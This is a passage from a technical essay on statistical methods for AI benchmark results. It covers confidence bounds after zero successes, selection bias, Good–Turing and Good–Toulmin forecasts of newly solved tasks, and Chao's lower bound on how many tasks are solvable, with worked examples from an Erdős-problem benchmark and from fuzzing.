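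The same problem arises when someone uses zero-success bounds to decide whether to buy more attempts. After 50 failures, the upper bound on pass@50 is 95%. Multiplying this by the 40 unsolved tasks in the invented benchmark suggests that another 50 runs could solve 38 of them. This forecast is far too optimistic because it assumes the highest value of p that the bound allows for every task at once.

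In a letter printed beside Browne's, Eddings proposes reporting how well each value of p explains the data, and using priors only when someone has to make a decision. After n failures, the likelihood of p relative to p = 0 is (1 − p)^n. This ratio equals one-twentieth at the 95% bound. The common cut-offs of one-eighth and one-thirty-second give upper limits of 4.1% and 6.7% after 50 failures. Winkler replies that this is useful but incomplete, because people usually do have to make a decision and need a probability to do so. He wants experimenters to choose a prior openly and show how other reasonable priors would change the result.

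For a single task with no others to compare it to, that is probably the best anyone can do. In a benchmark, the other tasks provide evidence about the prior. In the invented benchmark, about 45 tasks would be unsolved after 25 runs. The uniform prior predicts that the next 25 runs will solve about 22 of these, and the Jeffreys prior predicts about 13. The expected number calculated from the success counts is about five, so both priors describe these tasks poorly. Engineers face the same problem with equipment that has never failed. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reports that priors based on similar equipment often do better than noninformative ones. The equivalent here is a prior fitted to the whole benchmark.

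### Tasks chosen because they failed

The analysis so far assumes that the tester chooses a task before running any attempts. In practice, a tester runs the whole benchmark, picks out the tasks with no successes and calculates a bound for each.

Suppose all 100 tasks have p = 6%. The chance of 50 straight failures is 0.94^50, or 4.5%, so we expect four or five tasks to have no successes. For each of these, the tester wrongly reports, with 95% confidence, that p is at most 5.8%.

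The method still works as intended. A task with at least one success gets an upper limit of about 9% or more, which is correct, so the limits are right for 95 or 96 of the 100 tasks. This matches the method's stated coverage, but that coverage applies to all the tasks before anyone has seen the results. In this example, every error falls on a task with no successes, because those tasks get the lowest limit.

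How often the bound fails among unsolved tasks depends on the benchmark. If all the unsolved tasks are impossible, it never fails. On any benchmark, a task with p above 5.8% has less than a 5% chance of going unsolved in 50 attempts, so on average fewer than five of every 100 tasks tested will both go unsolved and have p above 5.8%. The tester can't tell which of the unsolved tasks these are.

To claim that every bound holds at once, the tester has to allow each task a smaller chance of error. With m tasks, allowing each one 0.05/m keeps the total at or below 5%, even if the results on different tasks are related. The bound becomes

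1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n) ≈ ln(m/0.05)/n.

For 100 tasks with 50 attempts each, the approximation gives a bound of 15.2% and the exact formula gives 14.1%, compared with 5.8% for a single task chosen in advance. The value of m must be 100, the number of tasks attempted, rather than 40, the number unsolved, because nobody knew beforehand which tasks would go unsolved. The correction grows slowly with m. About 127 attempts per task would lower the bound for all 100 tasks to 5.8%.

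Pooling the failures from unsolved tasks is a worse mistake, because the tester leaves out any task that had a success, so the pool can never contain one. The 40 unsolved tasks have 2,000 failures between them, and 3/2,000 gives an apparent upper bound of 0.15% on their average success probability. The same calculation fails for the 100 tasks with p = 6%. The four or five that go unsolved have about 225 failures between them, which gives a bound of 1.3%, less than a quarter of the true value.

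The tester can pool fresh attempts across tasks. If the tester fixes the list of 40 tasks, then makes 50 new attempts at each and sees only failures, the 2,000 new failures show that the average p on those tasks is at most 0.15%. The tasks needn't be equally hard. For a given average, the chance that every attempt fails is highest when all the tasks have the same p, so the bound is conservative when they differ. It also limits p on each task to about 6%, because the 40 probabilities add up to at most that much. The tester can't add the old failures to the new ones to tighten the result.

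### No solutions to 68 Erdős problems

Results on FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom introduced in September 2026, show how little a score of zero can establish about individual tasks. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two.

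Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. For any single conjecture, n = 1 and the bound on p is 95%, so a model that failed once could still solve the conjecture on most attempts.

The benchmark fixed its list of conjectures before the models ran, so we can pool a model's 68 attempts. If all 68 failed, the model's average success probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/68), or 4.3%, with 95% confidence. This allows an average of up to 2.9 solved conjectures per run. Astra solved two, which is within that range, so the zeros alone don't show that the other four models would typically solve fewer than two.

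Both selection mistakes are easy to make here too. Five models took the test, so a bound meant to hold for every model that scores zero should allow for five chances of error, which raises it from 4.3% to 6.5%. It is also a mistake to pool the four zero scores into 272 failures and calculate a bound of 1.1%, because this excludes Astra for having succeeded.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

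| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two conjectures that Astra solved in the benchmark run are the two it solved every time. We'd expect this, because a single attempt per task mostly finds the tasks with high p. For the last two in the table, a success rate of one in three would still produce three straight failures 30% of the time, so either could easily have been counted as unsolved.

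Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, 172 in all, and none succeeded. For a single conjecture, p could still be as high as 78% after two failures and 45% after five. Pooling all 172 attempts would give a bound of 1.7%, but these 56 conjectures are on the list only because Astra never solved them. The budgets and set-ups also varied, so each conjecture doesn't have a single success probability to bound.

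Even in the benchmark run, whether an attempt counts as a failure depends on the cost limit and the checker. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in that run, but it cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom counted the conjecture as unsolved at the $300 limit. A model that finds a correct argument must also write it in Lean, which can take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof about another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The 4.3% is therefore an upper limit on the average chance of a verified Lean proof for $300 or less, not on how often the models find the right idea.

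More attempts would narrow the per-task bounds, but fifty attempts at each of the 68 conjectures would cost about $1 million per model if every attempt used its full $300. Even then, the bound for a conjecture with no successes would be 5.8%, or 13% if it had to hold for all 68 at once.

Repeated failures can't show whether a task has a solution, but information from outside the test sometimes can. A conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and then p would be exactly zero for every model. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. A lack of answers therefore can't explain the four models' failures on those 17. It is still unknown whether any of the four could find one of those answers and verify it for $300.

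## Predicting how many more tasks further runs will solve

We can learn little about any single task from 50 failures, but we can use the six tasks the model solved exactly once to learn something about the invented benchmark's 40 unsolved tasks as a group.

I. J. Good published this idea in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) note that the method was widely used for decades before anyone had a satisfying theory of why it performs well.

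### Leaving one run out

The discovery rate is the expected number of unsolved tasks that the next run will solve, which is the sum of p over the unsolved tasks. We can't observe run 51, but we can treat any one of the 50 runs as if it came last. If we choose run 17, for example, its new tasks are the ones that the model solved in that run and in none of the other 49.

If we do this for every run in turn, each of the six tasks solved once counts as new exactly once, when we set aside the run that solved it. No other task ever counts. The average number of new tasks per run is therefore

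estimated discovery rate = Q1/N = 6/50 = 0.12,

or roughly one new task every eight runs.

If the model solves a task with probability p on each run, it solves the task exactly once in N runs with probability Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). Dividing by N gives p(1 − p)^(N − 1), the chance that the model fails the task in the first N − 1 runs and solves it in the next. So Q1/N is an unbiased estimate of the discovery rate after N − 1 runs, and slightly too high for the rate after N. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, derive the full correction, which for runs is Q1/N − Q2/C(N, 2) + Q3/C(N, 3) and so on. Here it lowers the estimate only from 0.120 to 0.117.

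The estimate also equals the last increase in the solved-count curve from the subset method, which rises from 60 − 6/50 = 59.88 tasks for 49 runs to 60 for all 50.

Dividing 0.12 by the 40 unsolved tasks gives an average success probability of 0.3%, twice the "upper bound" of 0.15% that came from wrongly pooling those tasks' failures. Good's method avoids this selection mistake because it uses tasks that the model did solve.

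### One species per draw, or a set of tasks

In Good's original model, each draw yields one species. An ecologist traps n animals one at a time, and the species' probabilities add up to 1. The missing mass is the total probability of the species not yet seen. Good estimates it as f1/n, where f1 is the number of species trapped exactly once. If 30 species appear exactly once among 1,000 animals, the next animal has about a 3% chance of belonging to a new species. The sample coverage is the remaining 97%.

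A benchmark run can solve many tasks, so the tasks' success probabilities can add up to far more than 1. Their sum is the expected number of tasks solved per run. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues studied this case in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019), with genetics in mind, where each new genome carries many variants. The formula is still Q1/N, but it gives an expected number of tasks instead of a probability. After a single run, for example, Q1/N is the number of tasks solved in that run.

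Their model assumes that items in a set appear independently of one another, which is reasonable for separate attempts at separate tasks unless something like a server fault affects a whole run. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, drops this assumption and proves many of the same guarantees for sets of limited size.

For runs, sample coverage is the share of expected successes that fall on tasks already solved. *STADS* estimates this as 1 − Q1/V, where V is the total number of successes. In the invented benchmark, V is between 299 (if the model solved each of the 43 easiest tasks six times) and 2,191 (if it solved them in every run), so the sample coverage is between 98% and 99.7%. Nearly every success in the next run will be on a task the model has already solved, even though 40% of the tasks are unsolved.

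### How far off the discovery rate could be

For one species per draw, Robbins showed in 1968 that the mean squared error of the estimated missing mass is below 1/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, a squared error exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time, so

|missing mass − f1/n| < √(20/n) with probability at least 95%.

With 1,000 animals this allows an error of 14 percentage points. Lee and Böhme cite later work that also finds errors of order 1/√n. These bounds hold for any species probabilities, so they are very loose when few species are rare.

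For runs, Ayed and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most

W²/N² + W(2N + 1)/(N(N + 1)),

where W is the expected number of tasks solved per run. In the invented benchmark W is somewhere between 6 and 44, which allows a typical error of 0.5 to 1.6 tasks per run. That is useless next to an estimate of 0.12. The trouble is that W consists mostly of easy tasks, which have almost no effect on the error.

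We can do better by looking at where the error comes from. A task solved once adds 1/N to the estimate and nothing to the true rate. An unsolved task adds p to the true rate and nothing to the estimate. All other tasks add nothing to either. Squaring these contributions, and using 2Q2/N² to estimate the sum of p² over unsolved tasks, gives

standard error ≈ √(Q1 + 2Q2)/N = √14/50 = 0.075.

The discovery rate is 0.12 ± 0.075 new tasks per run, so it could plausibly be close to zero or as high as one new task every four runs.

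### Forecasting more than one run

At a rate of 0.12 new tasks per run, 25 further runs would solve three new tasks. This estimate is a little high because the rate falls as the easier unsolved tasks get solved. After 25 of the 50 runs, we would expect about seven tasks to have been solved once, which gives a rate of 7/25 = 0.28, compared with 0.12 after all 50.

The correction originated in a question about butterflies. According to Eriksson, Alexander Corbet returned in the early 1940s from two years of trapping them in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another expedition would find. Fisher gave an answer, which Good and Toulmin improved in 1956.

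Suppose we plan tN further runs, so that t = 0.5 means 25 more. Write λ = Np for the number of successes we expect on a task in the first N runs. When p is small, the number of successes approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly r successes is e^(−λ)λ^r/r!. A task goes unsolved in the first N runs and then succeeds in the new ones with probability

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)).

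Expanding the bracket gives tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …, and multiplying through by e^(−λ) turns each term into t^r times the chance of exactly r successes, with alternating signs. Summed over tasks, those chances are the expected values of Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on. Replacing them with the observed counts gives the Good–Toulmin forecast:

new tasks in tN further runs ≈ tQ1 − t²Q2 + t³Q3 − t⁴Q4 + …

For one more run, t = 1/N and the first term is Q1/N. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) points out that the forecast then reduces to Good and Turing's estimate.

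Here is the running total for the invented benchmark as we add each term.

| Terms included | t = 0.5 (25 more runs) | t = 1 (50 more) | t = 4 (200 more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| Q1 to Q2 | 2.0 | 2 | −40 |
| Q1 to Q3 | 2.4 | 5 | 152 |
| Q1 to Q4 | 2.3 | 3 | −360 |
| Q1 to Q5 | 2.3 | 5 | 1,688 |

At t = 0.5 the total settles quickly at about 2.3 tasks. The same task-by-task reasoning as before, now including the randomness of the new runs, gives a standard error of about two tasks, so anything from zero to six new tasks would be unsurprising. At t = 1 the total hasn't settled. At t = 4 the total is absurd, since only 40 tasks are left to solve. The next term would subtract another 4,096 for every task solved six times.

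The Good–Toulmin forecast, which statisticians often call unbiased, is unbiased only under the Poisson approximation, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that no estimate based on success counts is unbiased beyond N runs. The approximation fails for easy tasks. For example, a task solved in all 50 runs contributes −t^50, which is negligible at t = 0.5 but subtracts a whole task from the forecast at t = 1. Rare species don't cause this problem, but most benchmarks contain some tasks that the model nearly always gets right, and it's sensible to leave these out of the sum.

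According to Eriksson, for t up to 1, the worst-case squared error of the Good–Toulmin forecast is at most twice the best any method can achieve. Beyond t = 1, its variance makes it unusable. Other methods work for larger t, but the data they need grows quickly with t. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that for t above 1, the best achievable squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(t + 1)). Halving the typical error takes about four times as much data at t = 1 and about 32 times as much at t = 4.

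### Smoothing, and the limit on any forecast

At t = 4, stopping the series early gives an answer that depends entirely on where we stop. The running totals are alternately too high and too low, so averaging over several stopping points cancels much of the error. Efron and Thisted did this in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. The modern version uses a random stopping point and multiplies each term by the probability that the series reaches it.

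*More for less* (2019), a paper on forecasting new genetic variants, gives two methods for cases where each draw yields a set. In one, the stopping point follows a binomial distribution with ½ log₂(Nt²/(t − 1)) trials, rounded down, and success probability 1/(t + 1). For N = 50 and t = 4, that means four trials with success probability 1/5.

| Term | Value at t = 4 | Chance of inclusion | Contribution |
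|---|---|---|---|
| tQ1 | 24 | 59% | 14.2 |
| −t²Q2 | −64 | 18% | −11.6 |
| t³Q3 | 192 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| −t⁴Q4 | −512 | 0.16% | −0.8 |
| Total | | | 7.0 |

The other recipe, which uses base-3 logarithms and a success probability of 2/(t + 2), gives 6.2. The smoothed forecast for 200 more runs is therefore six or seven new tasks, which is at least possible. But its standard error is about seven tasks with one recipe and nine with the other, and smoothing also adds some bias. With only six tasks solved once and four solved twice, I don't expect any recipe to do much better. Eriksson proposes a different weighting with tighter guarantees, but it relies on the same few counts.

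Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) that smoothed forecasts remain reliable up to a value of t that grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of draws, and that no method can forecast reliably beyond that range without extra assumptions. A tester would have to square the number of draws to double this limit on t.

An example shows why some such limit must exist. Suppose 20 of the 40 unsolved tasks have p = 0.0005. There is a 61% chance that none of them is solved in 50 runs, which would give the same success counts as if all 20 were impossible. Yet 5,000 further runs (t = 100) would solve about 18 of them.

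The theorem doesn't give a safe value of t for a particular benchmark. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, but "in proportion to" leaves the constant unspecified. The theorem also measures error relative to the number of further draws, which is a lenient standard here. A 10% error on 200 further runs would be 20 tasks, half of those still unsolved. Longer-range forecasts, and in the extreme case estimates of how many tasks are solvable at all, need an assumption about how success probabilities are spread across tasks.

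### What to record, and what to do when Q1 is zero

All of these methods require counting each task's successes over the same number of runs. Many testers stop attempting a task once the model solves it, which saves money but makes Q1 and Q2 unusable, because every solved task then has exactly one recorded success. For the invented benchmark, this would give Q1 = 60 and a discovery rate of 1.2 tasks per run, ten times too high.

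If the tester has only the run number of each task's first success, they can still count how many tasks the model first solved in, say, the last ten runs. In the invented benchmark we'd expect only one or two such tasks, so the estimate would be much noisier than one based on six.

A tester can save attempts by stopping each task after its fifth success. This doesn't change the smoothed forecast above, which uses only Q1 to Q4. To estimate the discovery rate alone, the tester can stop after the second success. Unsolved and rarely solved tasks still need all N attempts.

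When Q1 is zero, the estimated discovery rate is also zero, but further runs may still solve new tasks. If we expect μ tasks to be solved exactly once, and tasks succeed independently, the chance of seeing none is at most e^(−μ), which drops below 5% once μ exceeds 3. The rule of three therefore also applies to the benchmark as a whole, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the discovery rate is 3/N, or 0.06 tasks per run after 50 runs.

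The Good–Toulmin forecast can be negative when Q1 is zero, because its first remaining term is −t²Q2. If Q1 were zero in the invented benchmark and the other counts stayed the same, the forecast would be −0.7 new tasks in 25 runs. The tester should then report zero and the upper bound.

### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed forecast to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model knows, treating each theorem it could name as a species. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems, which gave up to 600,000 names per model. They checked the names against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page, and tallied how often each theorem appeared. They then forecast how many new theorems would appear in a further sample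 100 times as large. The "seen ratio" is the number of theorems named so far divided by the predicted total.

| Model | Theorems named | Predicted total | Seen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B-instruct | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B-instruct | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo-chat | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT-4o-chat | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 |
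| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 |

Li and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but had a higher predicted total, as we'd expect of a newer model.

Li and colleagues hid part of the answers, forecast how many new theorems the hidden part would contain, and got close to the true number. But they checked forecasts only up to t = 3, and the headline results use t = 100. The natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13, so t = 100 is probably well outside the range where anyone can guarantee a reliable forecast.

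One reason for choosing t = 100 was that the forecasts levelled off at around t = 80. I don't think this is good evidence that the models had run out of theorems, because with a fixed number of smoothing trials the formula levels off whatever the data. With eight trials, for example, it approaches 8Q1 − 28Q2 + 56Q3 − … as t grows, even if the model has thousands of obscure theorems left to name.

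The results also depend on how the question is put. Clearer instructions, and asking for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, raised both the number named and the predicted total. So did a higher temperature and turning off nucleus sampling. What the method estimates is how many theorems a model would name under one particular prompt and sampling method, which isn't the same as how many it knows. The table makes this hard to miss: it would be very surprising if a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters knew six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More likely, Claude kept giving the same famous ones. (Li and colleagues also note that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it.)

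### Residual risk in software testing

A fuzzer can run for days without finding a bug, and someone then has to decide whether to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme had no rule for how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience.

In *STADS*, Böhme proposes using the missing mass to bound the chance of a crash. Each test input belongs to a species defined by the path it takes through the program and whether it crashes the program. If no input has caused a crash so far, every input that would cause one belongs to an unseen species. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the missing mass, which Böhme estimates as f1/n.

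He tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library, using a popular fuzzer called AFL.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested (n) | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once (f1) | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Without this estimate, a tester would probably look at how long ago the fuzzer last found a new path. Böhme found that this measure can change by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its last new path 31 seconds earlier, which made it look far more productive than it was.

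However, f1/n is a weak bound on the risk of a crash. None of the 63.6 million inputs caused a crash, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n, or about 0.05 in a million. This is roughly 150 times lower than f1/n, the estimated missing mass, and it is a 95% confidence limit, whereas f1/n is only an estimate. f1/n is the lower of the two only when f1 is below three. It is more useful for estimating how much of the program's behaviour is still unreached, and for deciding whether to keep running the fuzzer.

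Both figures apply only to bugs that the tester's tools can detect. The tool in this example detects memory errors, and Böhme points out that it might miss an attack that gains extra privileges even if the fuzzer triggered one.

Both also assume that the probabilities stay fixed, but with AFL they change. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and generates further inputs from them, so new paths become easier to find. In one test, Böhme used the results from the first ten minutes to forecast that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. The actual figure was 83.3%. From one hour onwards, when the fuzzer's behaviour had become more stable, his forecasts were all within one percentage point. A benchmark tester who rewrites the prompt halfway through, after seeing which tasks failed, can expect the same kind of error.

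## Estimating how many tasks are solvable at all

A discovery rate of 0.12 new tasks per run doesn't determine how many of the 40 unsolved tasks the model could ever solve. Two tasks with p = 0.06 each would produce that rate, and so would 40 tasks with p = 0.003 each.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) recounts how this ambiguity led the statistician Anne Chao, in 1984, to propose estimating a lower bound on the total number of species. She thought it unreasonable to give a single estimate of the total, because the missing probability, however small, can be divided among arbitrarily many rare species.

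### Chao's lower bound

The bound uses the numbers of tasks solved once and twice. Leave out the impossible tasks for now, and write each expected count as a sum over the solvable ones:

- solvable but unsolved: E0 = Σ (1 − p)^N
- solved once: E1 = N × Σ p(1 − p)^(N − 1)
- solved twice: E2 = N(N − 1)/2 × Σ p²(1 − p)^(N − 2)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that for any two lists of numbers a and b, (Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² × Σ b². For each task, let a = (1 − p)^(N/2) and b = p(1 − p)^(N/2 − 1). Then a² is the task's term in the first sum, ab its term in the second and b² its term in the third. The inequality becomes

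(E1/N)² ≤ E0 × 2E2/(N(N − 1)),

and rearranging gives

E0 ≥ ((N − 1)/N) × E1²/(2E2).

Replacing E1 and E2 with the observed Q1 and Q2 gives Chao's estimate. For the invented benchmark, the estimate is (49/50) × 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.4 tasks, so at least about 64.4 of the 100 tasks are solvable.

The two sides are equal when the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are the same for every task. Tasks that the model solves often contribute little to any of the three sums, so in practice only the hard tasks need to be equally hard. Their odds are then the ratio of tasks solved twice to tasks solved once, multiplied by 2/49, which here gives (4/6) × 2/49 = 0.027. At those odds, if six tasks are solved once, we would expect another 4.4 solvable tasks among the unsolved.

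### Chao1 and Chao2

Chao published two versions of the estimate, one of which, Chao1, is for samples of individuals that each belong to one species. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a log of business activities, which reads A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. Two of the five distinct activities appear once and two appear twice, so the estimated total is 5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 6.

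Chao2 uses records of which species were seen on each sampling occasion, regardless of how many individuals were seen. Chao derived it in 1987 to estimate the size of animal populations from repeated trapping, and *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews its later use for counting species. A benchmark run corresponds to a sampling occasion because a model can solve many tasks in one run.

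With one attempt per task in each run, Chao1 and Chao2 use the same counts, and their formulas differ only by the factor (N − 1)/N. The choice matters more when attempts come in batches. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at every task each day, and one day a search tool returns a page that gives away an answer. Chao1 would count up to five successes on that task, while Chao2, with each day as one occasion, would count one.

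Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to check such estimates by regrouping the same data into different occasions, which should barely change the result. Pairing the 50 runs at random to make 25 occasions would change the estimate from 4.4 to about 4.3. If grouping the runs by day changed it much more, the tester should suspect that attempts on the same day weren't independent.

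### When the counts are small

Chao2 is very sensitive to chance when Q1 and Q2 are small. The estimate here is 4.4 further tasks. It would have been 8.0 if one of the tasks solved twice had been solved only once, and 2.5 if one of the tasks solved once had been solved twice.

The formula also fails when Q2 is zero. The bias-corrected form avoids this:

((N − 1)/N) × Q1(Q1 − 1)/(2(Q2 + 1)).

If Q1 and Q2 vary as Poisson counts, Q1(Q1 − 1) averages exactly the square of Q1's expected value, while Q1² averages more. 1/(Q2 + 1) averages slightly less than 1 divided by Q2's expected value. If the two counts are also independent, the average of the corrected estimate therefore never exceeds the true bound. For the invented benchmark, the corrected estimate is 2.9 further tasks, or 62.9 in all. With Q1 = 6 and Q2 = 0, it would be 14.7 further tasks.

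The usual variance formula for Chao2 has three parts. Writing A for (N − 1)/N and F for the estimated number of solvable tasks still unsolved, it is

F + (A × Q1/Q2)² × Q1 + (A × Q1²/(2Q2²))² × Q2.

The second and third terms come from chance variation in Q1 and Q2, and the first mostly from variation in the number of tasks solved. The sum here is 4.4 + 13.0 + 4.9 = 22.2, so the standard error is 4.7 tasks, slightly more than F. An ordinary 95% interval for the total would start at 55 tasks, although the model has already solved 60. The usual remedy is to treat the logarithm of F as normally distributed, which gives an interval from 60.8 to 84.4.

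That interval describes the uncertainty in Chao's lower bound, so more than 84 tasks could be solvable. The lower end is more useful, and a one-sided 95% limit calculated in the same way is about 61. After 50 runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that at least one more task is solvable. Even this is approximate, because it relies on just ten tasks.

### Unequal difficulty

Chao's figure is too low because real tasks differ in difficulty. Harder tasks are more likely to go unsolved, so the odds of success are lower on average for unsolved tasks than for tasks solved once. With lower odds, it takes more unsolved tasks to produce the same Q1.

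Suppose a benchmark has 10 hard tasks with p = 0.04 and 20 very hard ones with p = 0.002, and any other tasks are easy or impossible. After 50 runs, we would expect the following.

| | Hard tasks | Very hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | 1.3 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Solved once | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Solved twice | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Chao's formula gives 3.5 unsolved tasks instead of 19.4. The very hard tasks make up nearly all of the unsolved ones but add almost nothing to Q2.

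The estimate therefore can't serve as an upper limit, although it is easy to mistakenly use it as one. Böhme uses it to forecast further discoveries, which implicitly assumes that all the unseen species are equally rare. Applied to the invented benchmark, his formula predicts 4.4 × (1 − 0.9735^m) new tasks in m further runs. For 25 runs it predicts 2.2, close to the Good–Toulmin forecast of 2.3. For 200 runs it predicts 4.4, while the smoothed forecasts gave six or seven. Böhme's curve levels off at 64.4 tasks only because his formula sets that limit.

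### The total can't be identified

Even a better method couldn't reliably estimate the total number of solvable tasks from these runs, because impossible tasks and nearly impossible ones produce almost the same data. Suppose that 64 of the 100 tasks are solvable and 36 are impossible. If those 36 instead had p = 0.000001, all 100 would be solvable. In 50 runs, the model would make 1,800 attempts at the 36 tasks, with a 0.2% chance of even one success. Unless one of those attempts succeeds, the data are the same in both cases.

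It would take about 83,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success across the 36 tasks. Even then, we could repeat the argument with p = 0.000000001. For any number of runs, some p is small enough to make the two cases practically indistinguishable.

This also rules out a useful upper confidence limit. If a method's upper limit on the number of solvable tasks is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the tasks are like, then it must report 100 at least 95% of the time when all 100 tasks are solvable. When only 64 are solvable, the data are almost always the same, so the method must report 100 nearly as often.

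*Estimating the Number of Classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) proves a general version for Poisson counts. Any confidence interval for the total number of species must be one-sided, because the odds that a species goes unseen can change enormously while the expected data hardly change.

The number of solvable tasks can be hard to estimate even without tiny success probabilities. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) added that this happens even when every animal's chance of capture is above some minimum. Here is an example with two runs of a 100-task benchmark.

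| | 64 tasks with p = 0.5, 36 impossible | 80 tasks with p = 0.2, 20 with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsolved | 52 | 52 |
| Expected solved once | 32 | 32 |
| Expected solved twice | 16 | 16 |
| Solvable tasks | 64 | 100 |

Every solvable task has p of at least 0.2, yet the two cases have the same expected counts, so Chao2 estimates 64 solvable tasks in both. This estimate is exactly right in the first case, where the solvable tasks are equally hard, but 36 too low in the second.

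A larger benchmark with the same mix of tasks wouldn't help, because the proportions would still match. More runs would help only if we knew a minimum for p among solvable tasks, and nobody knows one for a real benchmark. If the minimum were 0.1, for example, each solvable task would have at most about a 0.5% chance of going unsolved in 50 runs, so we could take the number solved as the total number solvable.

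*On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives conditions under which the data determine the total, provided the probabilities follow a distribution from a known family. But Link found that two such families can fit the same data and imply different totals, so the answer depends on which family the analyst picks.

Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that the problem disappears if the analysis uses the complete likelihood, which includes the unknown population size. The two cases in the table do differ in more than their expected counts, since the number of tasks solved at least once would have a standard deviation of 3.5 in the first case and 4.4 in the second. But a tester sees only one such number and can't measure a standard deviation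 from it, so any identifiability this gives in theory is of little practical use here.

Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, makes a better objection, which is that Link was too pessimistic because the data still support lower bounds. We can therefore claim that at least about 64 tasks are solvable, or at least 61 if we are cautious. For a fixed number of attempts, we can give upper bounds as well as lower ones. The upper bound on the success probability of a task with no successes, set so that it holds for all 100 tasks at once, is 14.1%. Even a task at that bound has less than a 50% chance of being solved in four attempts, so we can say with 95% confidence that none of the 40 unsolved tasks has a 50% chance of being solved within four attempts. We can't make a similar claim for an unlimited number of attempts.

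### The known number of tasks

The benchmark has only 100 tasks, so the solved fraction must eventually level off between 0.60 and 1. Chao's estimate suggests it will level off at 0.64 or higher.

Chao2 does not use Q0, the number of unsolved tasks. This is partly an advantage, since adding 1,000 impossible tasks to the benchmark leaves the estimate unchanged at 64.4. But the estimate can also exceed the number of tasks available. With Q1 = 15 and Q2 = 1, for example, the formula gives 110 further solvable tasks when only 40 remain. The tester should then cap the estimate at 100, the size of the benchmark, but should not conclude that every task is solvable, because such a result mostly shows that Q2 is too small to give a reliable estimate.

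We can sometimes lower the limit of 100 by reading the unsolved tasks. If three of them ask for mathematical objects that someone has proved not to exist, at most 97 tasks are solvable. But if the sampling method can produce any sequence of tokens, we know before running the model that the true total may be close to 100. Chao's figure of 64.4 would then be a correct but very weak lower bound.

### The jackknife and sample coverage

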